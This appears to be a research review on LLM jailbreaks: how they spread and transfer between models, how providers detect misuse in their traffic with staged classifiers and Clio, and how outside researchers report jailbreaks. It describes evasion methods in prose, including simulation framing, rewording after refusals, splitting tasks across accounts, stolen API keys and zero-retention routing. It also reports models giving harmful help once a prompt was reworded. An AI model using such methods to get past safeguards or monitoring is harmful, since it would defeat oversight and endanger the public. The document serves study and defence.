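Creo and colleagues compared the groups using Cliff's delta. If X and Y are the scores of a randomly chosen jailbreak conversation and a randomly chosen ordinary one on some measure, then δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y). It is 0 when neither group tends to score higher and 1 or −1 when the groups don't overlap. The team treated values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. Across 36 comparisons the average was 0.016, and only three fell outside that range. The largest, 0.20, was for length, which means a successful jailbreak was longer than an ordinary conversation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if neither group tended to be longer.

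The complexity and toxicity of users' messages also stayed about the same over time. The assistant's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which the team attributes to updates of the models behind ChatGPT. They conclude that ordinary users have reached a limit on how complex their jailbreaks can be, perhaps for linguistic or cognitive reasons, and that defenders can stay ahead of them. They also warn that academic research may be the only source of much more complex jailbreaks, so publishing one could threaten the defenders' lead.

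The weakest part of the study is its definition of a jailbreak. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets an offensive reply may count as a successful jailbreaker, while a polite request for help with a pathogen, answered in dry technical language, would probably count as an ordinary conversation. Well-disguised attacks may therefore have ended up in the comparison group, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

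The measures also cover only the text, not how clever the idea behind it was. LayerX's false claim of a professional purpose took only a few plain sentences. A flat trend in complexity is less reassuring if simple messages are enough to jailbreak a model.

Public logs probably also miss the most capable attackers. ShareGPT contains only conversations that users chose to share. A state hacking team, or someone using their own software to split a task across many accounts, is unlikely to appear in any of the six datasets. The trend over time comes from WildChat alone, because the other datasets either have no dates or cover short periods. That trend describes the era of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

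*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of change. The team assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Within nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Part of this timeline is simulated, since the team sampled jailbreaks for each day according to their votes on JailbreakChat, so the drift reflects changes in what was popular on one website as well as new jailbreaks.

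The two findings are compatible, because jailbreaks can change enough to get past a fixed detector without becoming more complex. Piet and colleagues also found that the change was gradual enough for a detector to keep up by retraining every week on its own labels, which counts against a runaway race between attackers and defenders in 2023. Neither study can show whether skilled attackers have escalated since then. The time and money that experts need to find a working jailbreak would probably measure that better than the complexity of users' messages.

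### How people pick up techniques from one another

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied the copying of attacks in Tensor Trust, an online game about prompt injection. Each player guards a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model, and other players try to break in by submitting text that makes the model reply "access granted". Players can read every attack on their own account, along with the model's reply and the result. The designers intended this history to help players repair their defences, and expected some to copy the attacks too.

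The records cover 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024, of which 415,644 were on other players and the rest were tests. For each of 245,829 attacks that a player received, the researchers chose up to five other texts that were circulating among similar players at the time but never reached that player. They then checked whether the player used the received text or any of the others on someone else within a week. Comparing texts for the same player at the same time controls for the fact that active players both receive and make more attacks.

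| What happened to the text | Players who used it on somebody else within a week |
|---|---|
| Circulated but never reached the player | 0.03% |
| Reached the player and failed | 0.72% |
| Near miss | 1.0% |
| Failed, but revealed the player's access code | 7.4% |
| Broke the player's defence | 10.0% |

The gap between successful attacks and texts the player never received stayed between 8.8 and 10.0 percentage points with further statistical controls. Of the reuse of successful attacks in the first two weeks, 81% happened within a day.

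In a near miss, the model's reply began with "access granted" but continued with other text, so the game scored it as a failure. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study judged that 69% of a sample of these replies granted access. But players copied near misses barely more often than ordinary failures. They seem to have cared more about whether an attack succeeded in the game than about how the reply looked.

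Receiving a successful attack affected which text players used but had almost no effect on whether they attacked at all. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six began with a text they had received. Copying was concentrated among players who already attacked often. Players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week were 17.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a successful text than a failed one. Among players who had made none, the difference was 0.4 points.

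Copied texts, meaning those that attackers had received before first using them, made up 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the analysis but 23.2% of those that tricked the model into granting access directly. A defender who counted only new techniques would miss many of the successful attacks in this game.

The same players also repaired their defences. The breached account's owner returned within a week after 27% of 12,531 breaches. Owners who returned changed their defence within the week in 78% of cases, and in 45% they used the same kind of attack on someone else. Attacks closely resembling the one that caused the breach succeeded 52% of the time before the change and 22% after it, while their success rate against other players stayed at about 25%. In the 203 breaches that allowed the strictest comparison, the success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the repaired account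 than against others (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2). But the exact text that had caused the breach still worked 36% of the time after the change.

Chen and colleagues could not randomise who received which attack, and the records don't show whether a player opened the history. The researchers found no sign that players had picked up the attacker's other texts, as they should have if they had learned the attacks through contact with the attacker outside the game.

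The result applies only partly to jailbreaks. Both kinds of attack are plain text that any reader can reuse. But a company targeted by a jailbreak has no reason to use it against someone else, and jailbreaks spread because the people who find them post or sell them. A jailbreaker also has to judge whether an answer is any good, whereas players in the game were told who had won. The players were volunteers competing for virtual money against 2023 models, so the percentages can't be applied directly outside the game.

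Jailbreakers probably also prefer techniques that have worked, and their activity is probably also concentrated in a few people, like the small group of accounts that kept refining prompts in Shen's collection. A jump in attempts after someone publishes a jailbreak may come mostly from existing jailbreakers changing their method. Analysts can check this by counting accounts separately from attempts.

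### Why one technique works on several models

Techniques also spread from one model to another, often unchanged. The researchers who put requests into verse got past 31 systems. One explanation is that models resemble one another internally. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each from every model. They measured a jailbreak's strength by the average harmfulness of the ten answers and its success by the score of the most harmful one.

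The team measured how similar two models are using 10,000 harmless prompts. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. For each model, the team linked every prompt to the 100 others with the closest representations. The similarity of two models is the number of links they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. For example, if a question about baking is close to a question about chemistry in one model, the two will tend to be close in a similar model.

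A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity is only part of the explanation. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues made some models more similar by training them on other models' answers to harmless questions, and jailbreaks then transferred more often. This is fairly good evidence that similarity itself helps jailbreaks transfer, and not only the training data and methods that similar models often share. It also suggests that the weakness lies partly in how models represent text in general, so better refusal training may not remove it.

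These were open models tested without outer filters, and each conversation was one prompt and one answer. A commercial product's own safety classifiers could block a jailbreak that works on the underlying model, which is why Angell and colleagues recommend such external safeguards.

A jailbreak technique that works on models from five providers is still one technique, but adding up the providers' totals would count it five times. A technique that transfers between models can also last longer, because it may keep working when a provider replaces a model with a similar successor.

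### Publishing a jailbreak or keeping it private

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it, report it, sell it or keep it secret. Publishing brings attention and puts pressure on the company to fix the flaw, and some people do it on principle. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview with Pliny the Liberator and a colleague, introduces their group of 28 hackers, BT6, as devoted to "radical transparency". The Indian Express reported that others hoard new jailbreaks so they can use them before AI companies close the loopholes.

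The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* works out when hoarding would pay. It assumes that a jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so that its chance of still working halves over that time. It also assumes that AI capabilities double every τ months and that each doubling adds one unit to the value of misusing a model. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

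U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor falls as the jailbreak ages and the second grows as models improve. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay, Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or no delay if that is negative. The essay takes a doubling time τ of about 4.3 months from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. If the half-life h is a year, the attacker should wait about 13 months and can expect nearly twice the value of using the jailbreak immediately, but if it is three months, waiting gains almost nothing.

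The conclusion depends heavily on the half-life, which nobody seems to have measured for privately held jailbreaks. The essay cites an estimate that undisclosed flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years, but providers can sometimes block a known jailbreak within weeks. The calculation also assumes that a jailbreak is used only once, whereas a careful attacker might use one several times before anyone notices. And a criminal who needs money this month won't wait a year to use one. The argument gives a reason to suspect that skilled attackers are holding jailbreaks back, but no evidence that they are.

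Because some attackers keep their jailbreaks secret, every public count is biased towards jailbreaks from people who want attention, and the size of this bias can change over time. If providers fix jailbreaks faster, attackers gain less from hoarding them and may publish more, so the count could rise because the defence has improved. The release of a much more capable model could also lead attackers to use jailbreaks they had been saving, and observers would see a burst of jailbreaks that looked new but were months old.

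0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* suggests that publicised jailbreaks are only some of those that work. 0DIN, which pays outsiders for reports of jailbreaks, writes that it had 11 working ones for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when one published by Pliny was getting the attention. The company calls 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before testing was complete. These are 0DIN's own figures, and it also sells a tool for running such tests.

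0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8, and presents the later fall to 11 as real progress. Some of it probably is, but the shorter testing window lowered the last figure by an unknown amount. The company also recommends testing against catalogues of known attacks, which newer models may resist simply because developers have had time to study them. The totals also combine narrow and universal jailbreaks.

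### Use by criminal and extremist groups

Very little public evidence comes from people who saw the misuse themselves. The strongest case is the Chinese state-sponsored operation that Anthropic found in its own records. This is one company's account of its own product, but Anthropic could examine what the hackers had asked Claude to do. Because the hackers were working for a state, the case is poor evidence about criminal gangs or extremist movements.

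The evidence on extremists is thinner. According to The Indian Express, counterterrorism researchers were already watching far-right extremists discuss on social media three years ago how to get "awful but lawful" AI content past moderators. Moderators enforce a social network's rules on what people may post, and evading them doesn't necessarily require a jailbreak. The report is evidence that extremists were interested in AI, but not that they were breaking its safeguards.

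Most of the public evidence on criminal use of jailbreaks concerns what sellers advertise, as in the Telegram trade that IT Brew described. Advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that any buyer received something that worked or committed a crime with it.

Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney got a commercial model to plan a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party by calling the task a simulation. A real campaigner could presumably do the same, but laboratory demonstrations like this one are not evidence that any has.

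Claims that organised criminals depend on jailbreaks at any scale, or that an extremist group has used one to get help with a weapon, therefore remain allegations. The claim that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks is a guess, which the essay on hoarding calls "reasonably likely". To establish any of these claims, an investigator would have to connect a particular conversation with a particular crime, and usually only the provider or the police can see the conversation.

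## Finding jailbreaks in the provider's own traffic

The company that runs a model usually has records of the conversations in which people tried a jailbreak, including the model's answers, and details of the accounts involved, whereas public posts don't show who used it. In offline monitoring, analysts search the company's records.

### Signs in the traffic

One sign of a jailbreak attempt is a user who keeps rewording the same request after each refusal. Novelists and security testers do this too, so analysts can use it only to decide which conversations to examine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a user in China, apparently a police academy student, asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the user changed the prompt, it wrote guidance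 that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

Some attackers test more systematically. An AI laboratory that wanted Claude's hidden reasoning as training data for its own model sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting it. Most failed, and the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A provider that notices a burst of requests like this could learn which techniques work before the larger campaign begins.

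The same text may also appear across many accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns in its traffic. The tool found a large group of conversations in which many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In another group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on one topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam.

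Account details can connect users who never send the same text. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links a cluster of ChatGPT accounts to known hacking groups, partly because someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address used to register one of the accounts. Anthropic noticed that two Chinese surveillance operations reached Claude through the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Many unrelated people use such services, so a shared exit point would be weak evidence on its own.

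People running influence operations sometimes describe their work to the model. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed how the people behind one operation tried to avoid detection. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) recounts an earlier case in which ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The users later asked it to improve status reports on the same campaign, which suggests that they had gone ahead without its help. Anyone counting only blocked requests would have recorded the refusal as a success for the safeguards.

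### Screening millions of conversations

Having a powerful model read every conversation would be expensive, so a provider can start with a cheap screen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does this to block harmful exchanges as they happen, using a light classifier that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate and more expensive classifier. Because the light classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, it can flag a larger share of traffic without blocking more users. The same arrangement suits offline monitoring, where no user is waiting for an answer, so the second stage can take hours.

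One stage is rarely enough. Suppose that a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which are jailbreaks. If the first stage catches 95% of the jailbreaks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 95 jailbreaks and about 10,000 harmless conversations. The second stage reads only the flagged conversations. If it catches 95% of those 95 jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, it flags about 90 jailbreaks and 100 harmless conversations.

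| | Jailbreaks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The first stage alone would produce too many false alarms for reviewers to handle, but about half of the alarms left after the second stage are real. Reviewing the remaining 190 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 32 hours, or one working day for four people.

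This calculation assumes that the two stages err independently, so the second is no more likely to misclassify a conversation that the first got wrong. Real classifiers probably don't behave like this, since both can flag the same harmless question about network security. If the second stage wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless conversations it received, there would be about 2,000 false alarms a day, and the provider would need more than 40 reviewers. Shared mistakes about jailbreaks do less damage in this design. If both stages tend to miss the same jailbreaks, the second will miss fewer of the 95 that the first caught, and the final number caught will be between 90 and 95.

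The five jailbreaks that the first stage missed never reach the second. They are among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of these at random would have only about a 0.5% chance of finding any of them. To estimate how much a screen misses, a provider could run known jailbreaks through it, including ones from public trackers, but the result might be a poor guide to how well the screen catches new techniques.

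Analysts can increase the share of alarms that are real by searching a smaller group in which misuse is more common. Suppose 50 of the 100 jailbreaks come from 100,000 conversations on accounts with links to banned users. The first stage alone would flag about 48 jailbreaks and 100 harmless conversations in that group, so about a third of its alarms would be real. Anthropic ran this kind of search on 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

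### Grouping similar cases with Clio

When a screen flags thousands of conversations, grouping similar ones means reviewers don't have to judge each one separately. If 60 of the 90 jailbreaks in the example used the same popular prompt, a reviewer could deal with those 60 together.

Clio first has a model write a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Like *PrompTrend*, it converts these descriptions into numbers that represent their meaning. The k-means algorithm then sorts them into groups whose members are close to the group's average. A model writes a title and summary for each group based on a sample of its members, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. They can colour the groups by measures such as growth or the share of refusals, so they don't need to know in advance what they are looking for. After Claude gained the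 ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability, because it didn't expect its testers to have anticipated every risk.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Sorting conversations by topic is easier than recognising a well-disguised attack, so this figure doesn't measure how well Clio finds jailbreaks. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, processing the 10 million conversations in the example would cost about $4,900 a day.

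Clio also grouped conversations from several abusive campaigns whose formats, Tamkin and colleagues report, would have evaded a simple search for matching text.

Clio can also help a provider find weaknesses in its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the average score of each group with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the disagreements exposed errors in the classifiers. They wrongly flagged conversations about job applications, security-related programming and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group devoted to "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

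A missed conversation isn't necessarily a successful jailbreak, since Claude may have refused the request anyway. The comparison also depends on the scoring model being correct. If the same disguise fools both that model and the classifiers, the conversation will look harmless and nobody will investigate the group.

Clio's main weakness for this purpose is that it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues write that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It should be better at finding a popular jailbreak than one that a skilled attacker keeps private. The screening stages have to catch the private ones.

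### Human review and the response

At Anthropic, a small number of authorised staff review suspicious groups and can read the conversations behind them. When Tamkin and colleagues described the system, the company did not automatically ban or restrict accounts based on a Clio group alone, because a group may include people who have done nothing wrong. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators next work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts, pass their findings to the people who maintain the safeguards and sometimes share them with governments or other companies. Some investigations begin with a tip from a partner or something in a public source instead of the traffic.

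The right response depends on what the reviewers find. A new rule can quickly stop a prompt that many people are copying word for word, though small changes to the prompt may get past it. Retraining a classifier makes more sense when reviewers find many variants of one technique. A ban suits a persistent operator whose individual requests look ordinary, because a filter strict enough to stop those requests would also block many legitimate users.

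A provider can also combine these responses. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. It then studied what the users had done, updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users, and expanded its probes to cover the high-risk behaviour it had found.

### Two cases that blocking did not stop

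In the clearest published example, a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many requests but not all. The group hid what the software was for and split the work among sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development, banned the accounts and shared information with outside partners.

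Anthropic gives no dates for the group's first request or for the ban, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. The group test-fired a guided rocket before it was detected. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic says it has used lessons from this and five related investigations to improve its safeguards, and it has launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. The ban may have had a limited effect, since the group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

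The timing is clearer in a case Anthropic discovered in May 2026. A researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's biology classifiers block the most dangerous work of this kind on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the models had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and planning, and it doesn't claim that the researcher meant harm. It banned the researcher's account and used the findings in its safeguards and enforcement.

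This was more a gap in coverage than a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the researcher didn't need a clever prompt to use a model with lighter safeguards. Blocking still reduced the harm by keeping the work off the stronger models. The lesson for defenders is to monitor older models too, since stricter safeguards on a new model may push people towards an older one.

Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Neither source can establish how many operations escaped detection, or whether monitoring catches most misuse or only careless misuse.

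Anthropic reports no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these cases apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This may be evidence that the stronger safeguards work, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months by the end of August, including the weeks it was suspended, and a skilled attacker might have escaped notice.

### Privacy and traffic that providers do not keep

Companies have good reasons to limit what a provider can read, since employees may give a model medical records, legal advice or unreleased code. Clio's ordinary reports on how people use Claude protect privacy by leaving out groups with too few accounts or conversations and removing summaries that contain private information. These protections may be imperfect, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies ways to extract private information from such summaries.

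For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final check on summaries, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. This makes enforcement possible, but users have to trust the company's limits on who may look and why. A provider can monitor its own staff more freely. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring everything that Astra and similar models do in internal use, including their written reasoning.

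Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. A classifier can still block a harmful exchange as it happens, but analysts can't search the traffic later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that effective detection requires storing data long enough to compare it across time and accounts.

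From 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore required these customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, this overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Forrester also reports that Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data, to log all human access to it and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

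Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult to accept. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that the company was backing away from it. The replacement combines automated monitoring with the option to keep the stored data in cloud systems that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to phase it in from autumn 2026, so despite the headline, customers without special authorisation still had to accept 30-day retention to use models such as Fable 5.1. OpenAI had announced its own system in August, meant to monitor business traffic without retaining prompts and answers.

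These systems could protect privacy and still catch misuse within one customer's traffic, but connecting that traffic with suspicious activity elsewhere may be harder if no single team can search both. Even with 30-day storage, a provider will normally have deleted an attacker's first request before the second arrives if the two are six weeks apart, unless it had already flagged the account.

An investigation in May 2026 shows how attackers can exploit zero retention. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator regained access within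 days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention agreements.

### Work split across accounts and providers

Monitoring becomes less reliable when an account doesn't correspond to one person. An Iranian operator spread work on malware across free accounts in 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into smaller sessions. An analyst would have to combine those sessions to see what the operator was building.

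Resellers cause the opposite problem, because many people use one account. In another of Anthropic's cases, a single account relayed tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. One customer used it to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. A history that mixes so many people's requests is hard to interpret, and banning the account cuts off every customer without identifying any of them.

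Attackers also use stolen API keys, the codes that allow a customer's software to use a model. Their requests then appear under the name of a legitimate business. One hacker who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. A sudden change in what a customer asks for may be the best sign of a stolen key, but the provider can notice the change only if it has kept enough of that customer's earlier traffic.

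No provider can see what a user does on another company's model. The virus-research platform automatically sent a competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly disrupting groups that seemed to use several models. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that it tied to a Russian influence operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material.

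Companies can recover some of the missing information by sharing what they find. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a paper on sharing and incident response from May 2026. Anthropic says it has passed findings to other affected laboratories in several cases. But someone has to recognise the misuse first. If each company sees only an ordinary-looking part of a task, they may have no reason to contact each other.

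Sharing can't help with open-weight models that people run on their own computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account and stopped further development of the platform with Claude, but the finished platform ran on local models and remained in use.

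## Taking in reports from outside researchers

A provider that searches its own traffic can find only the jailbreaks that someone has already used on its service. Outside researchers find others, and if they report one privately, the provider may be able to block it before an attacker discovers it. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued in AI Frontiers that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. They want AI companies to adopt coordinated disclosure, a software security practice in which researchers report a flaw privately, allow time for a fix and then publish.

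Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS, has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which counted universal jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini. FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for developers, including OpenAI, so it would probably benefit if companies relied more on outside testers. The companies' own pages support much, but not all, of what the two authors claim.

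### What a working channel needs

Researchers need a reporting address that they can find and that reaches someone who can get the safeguards changed. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI companies and found that 96 had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 48 mentioned flaws specific to AI. Of those 48, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

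Researchers may not know about the reporting channels that exist. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, which adds to the confusion.

Testers also need legal protection. Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks the provider's rules, and the provider's analysts may mistake a tester for an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protecting testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions, provided that they disclose responsibly and don't misuse what they find. It also points out that companies can give permission to test, and promise not to retaliate, in their own published terms without waiting for a new law.

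A published grading standard helps researchers judge whether a finding will count, and lets outsiders check the company's decision. A deadline for the fix gives the company a reason to act, and the researcher knows how long to stay silent. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of flaws in ordinary software to the companies responsible, allows 120 days for a fix. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in research on software flaws, examined 1,417 of the initiative's advisories. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, which suggests that many companies work to the deadline. Google's Chrome team took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2026.

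A jailbreak may take less time to fix if a classifier can block it, as with Anthropic's fix in June. The company and the researcher would also have to agree on what counts as fixed, because reworded versions of a blocked jailbreak may still work.

Finally, the channel needs rules on publication that cover what a researcher may reveal, when, and whom else they may warn in the meantime.

The company has to be able to reproduce the problem. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached it through a website, the developer's programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or provide a free-text box for the rest. The forms range from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 at MITRE, a US research organisation. Extra detail speeds up the company's assessment, but a long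 form discourages people from reporting.

Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Only one, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which a well-meaning reporter could distribute illegally by attaching it as evidence.

A reporting channel can also receive more reports than its staff can handle. *SoK* reports that outside maintainers of ordinary software fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that people sent them in bulk. Automated searches could cause the same problem for jailbreaks. FAR.AI's search of Grok combined a few simple techniques into hundreds of jailbreaks, and a company would probably find one report on each technique more useful than one on each jailbreak.

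### The channels that developers offer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with specific channels for jailbreaks. These were the terms in summer 2026:

| Channel | What it covers | Who can report | Reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
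| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Restricted by a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

The essay describes the two bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the companies' own pages mention only biology, so neither bounty would cover a jailbreak for chemical weapons.

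Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) asks participants to get past the company's classifiers and obtain detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic gives them free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers. It pays them according to how detailed and accurate the answers are, using an internal standard and its own discretion.

OpenAI's test is easier for outsiders to understand. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward. By the time Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for year-round programmes, both companies already ran one for biology. Neither company's description of its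 bounty gives a deadline for fixing reported jailbreaks.

After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened its cyber programme on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement and may tell other affected developers. Anthropic has also promised that a team will watch its main submission channels around the clock, and said it will notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. Its announcements of the programme cover only Fable 5.

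OpenAI also runs a public bounty for safety problems. In March 2026, it excluded jailbreaks from the bounty but said it might reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear fix (OpenAI, 2026). The essay doesn't mention this limited possibility of a reward.

The essay goes too far in saying that no safe method of disclosure exists outside the bounties. Ordinary contact channels can work, though researchers can't count on them. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded within days to a submission through its content form in May, but two reports to Anthropic's user-safety address received no meaningful feedback.

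Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Google says this is because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

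A developer may be able to block a known technique quickly but still need years to correct the weakness that made it possible. Detailed reports are worth accepting even when the fix is slow, because analysts could search the developer's traffic for the technique in the meantime.

Google's feedback tools are a poor substitute for reports from outside researchers. Researchers who tried them could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but had no place to explain the jailbreak method. They got no acknowledgement when they marked an answer as unsafe, and the form for reporting unlawful answers said Google might take no action.

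### Unanswered reports and disputed grades

SpaceXAI tells researchers to report problems with its models to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak there, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

That is a single case, but *Whisper Leak* (2025) gives a wider view of how AI companies handle reports. It describes a side channel, a flaw that leaks information through the way a service operates. Although this wasn't a jailbreak, many of the same companies had to respond. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. By then, the paper reports, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes. Other providers declined to, and several never replied despite repeated messages. xAI's fix suggests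 that the company could act on an outside report when it treated the problem as a security flaw.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore jailbreak reports because a written record could help people sue them for negligence. They cite a warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill limiting developers' liability. This is evidence that companies worry about liability, but it doesn't show that any company ignored a report for that reason. A small team receiving many poor reports could be just as slow to reply.

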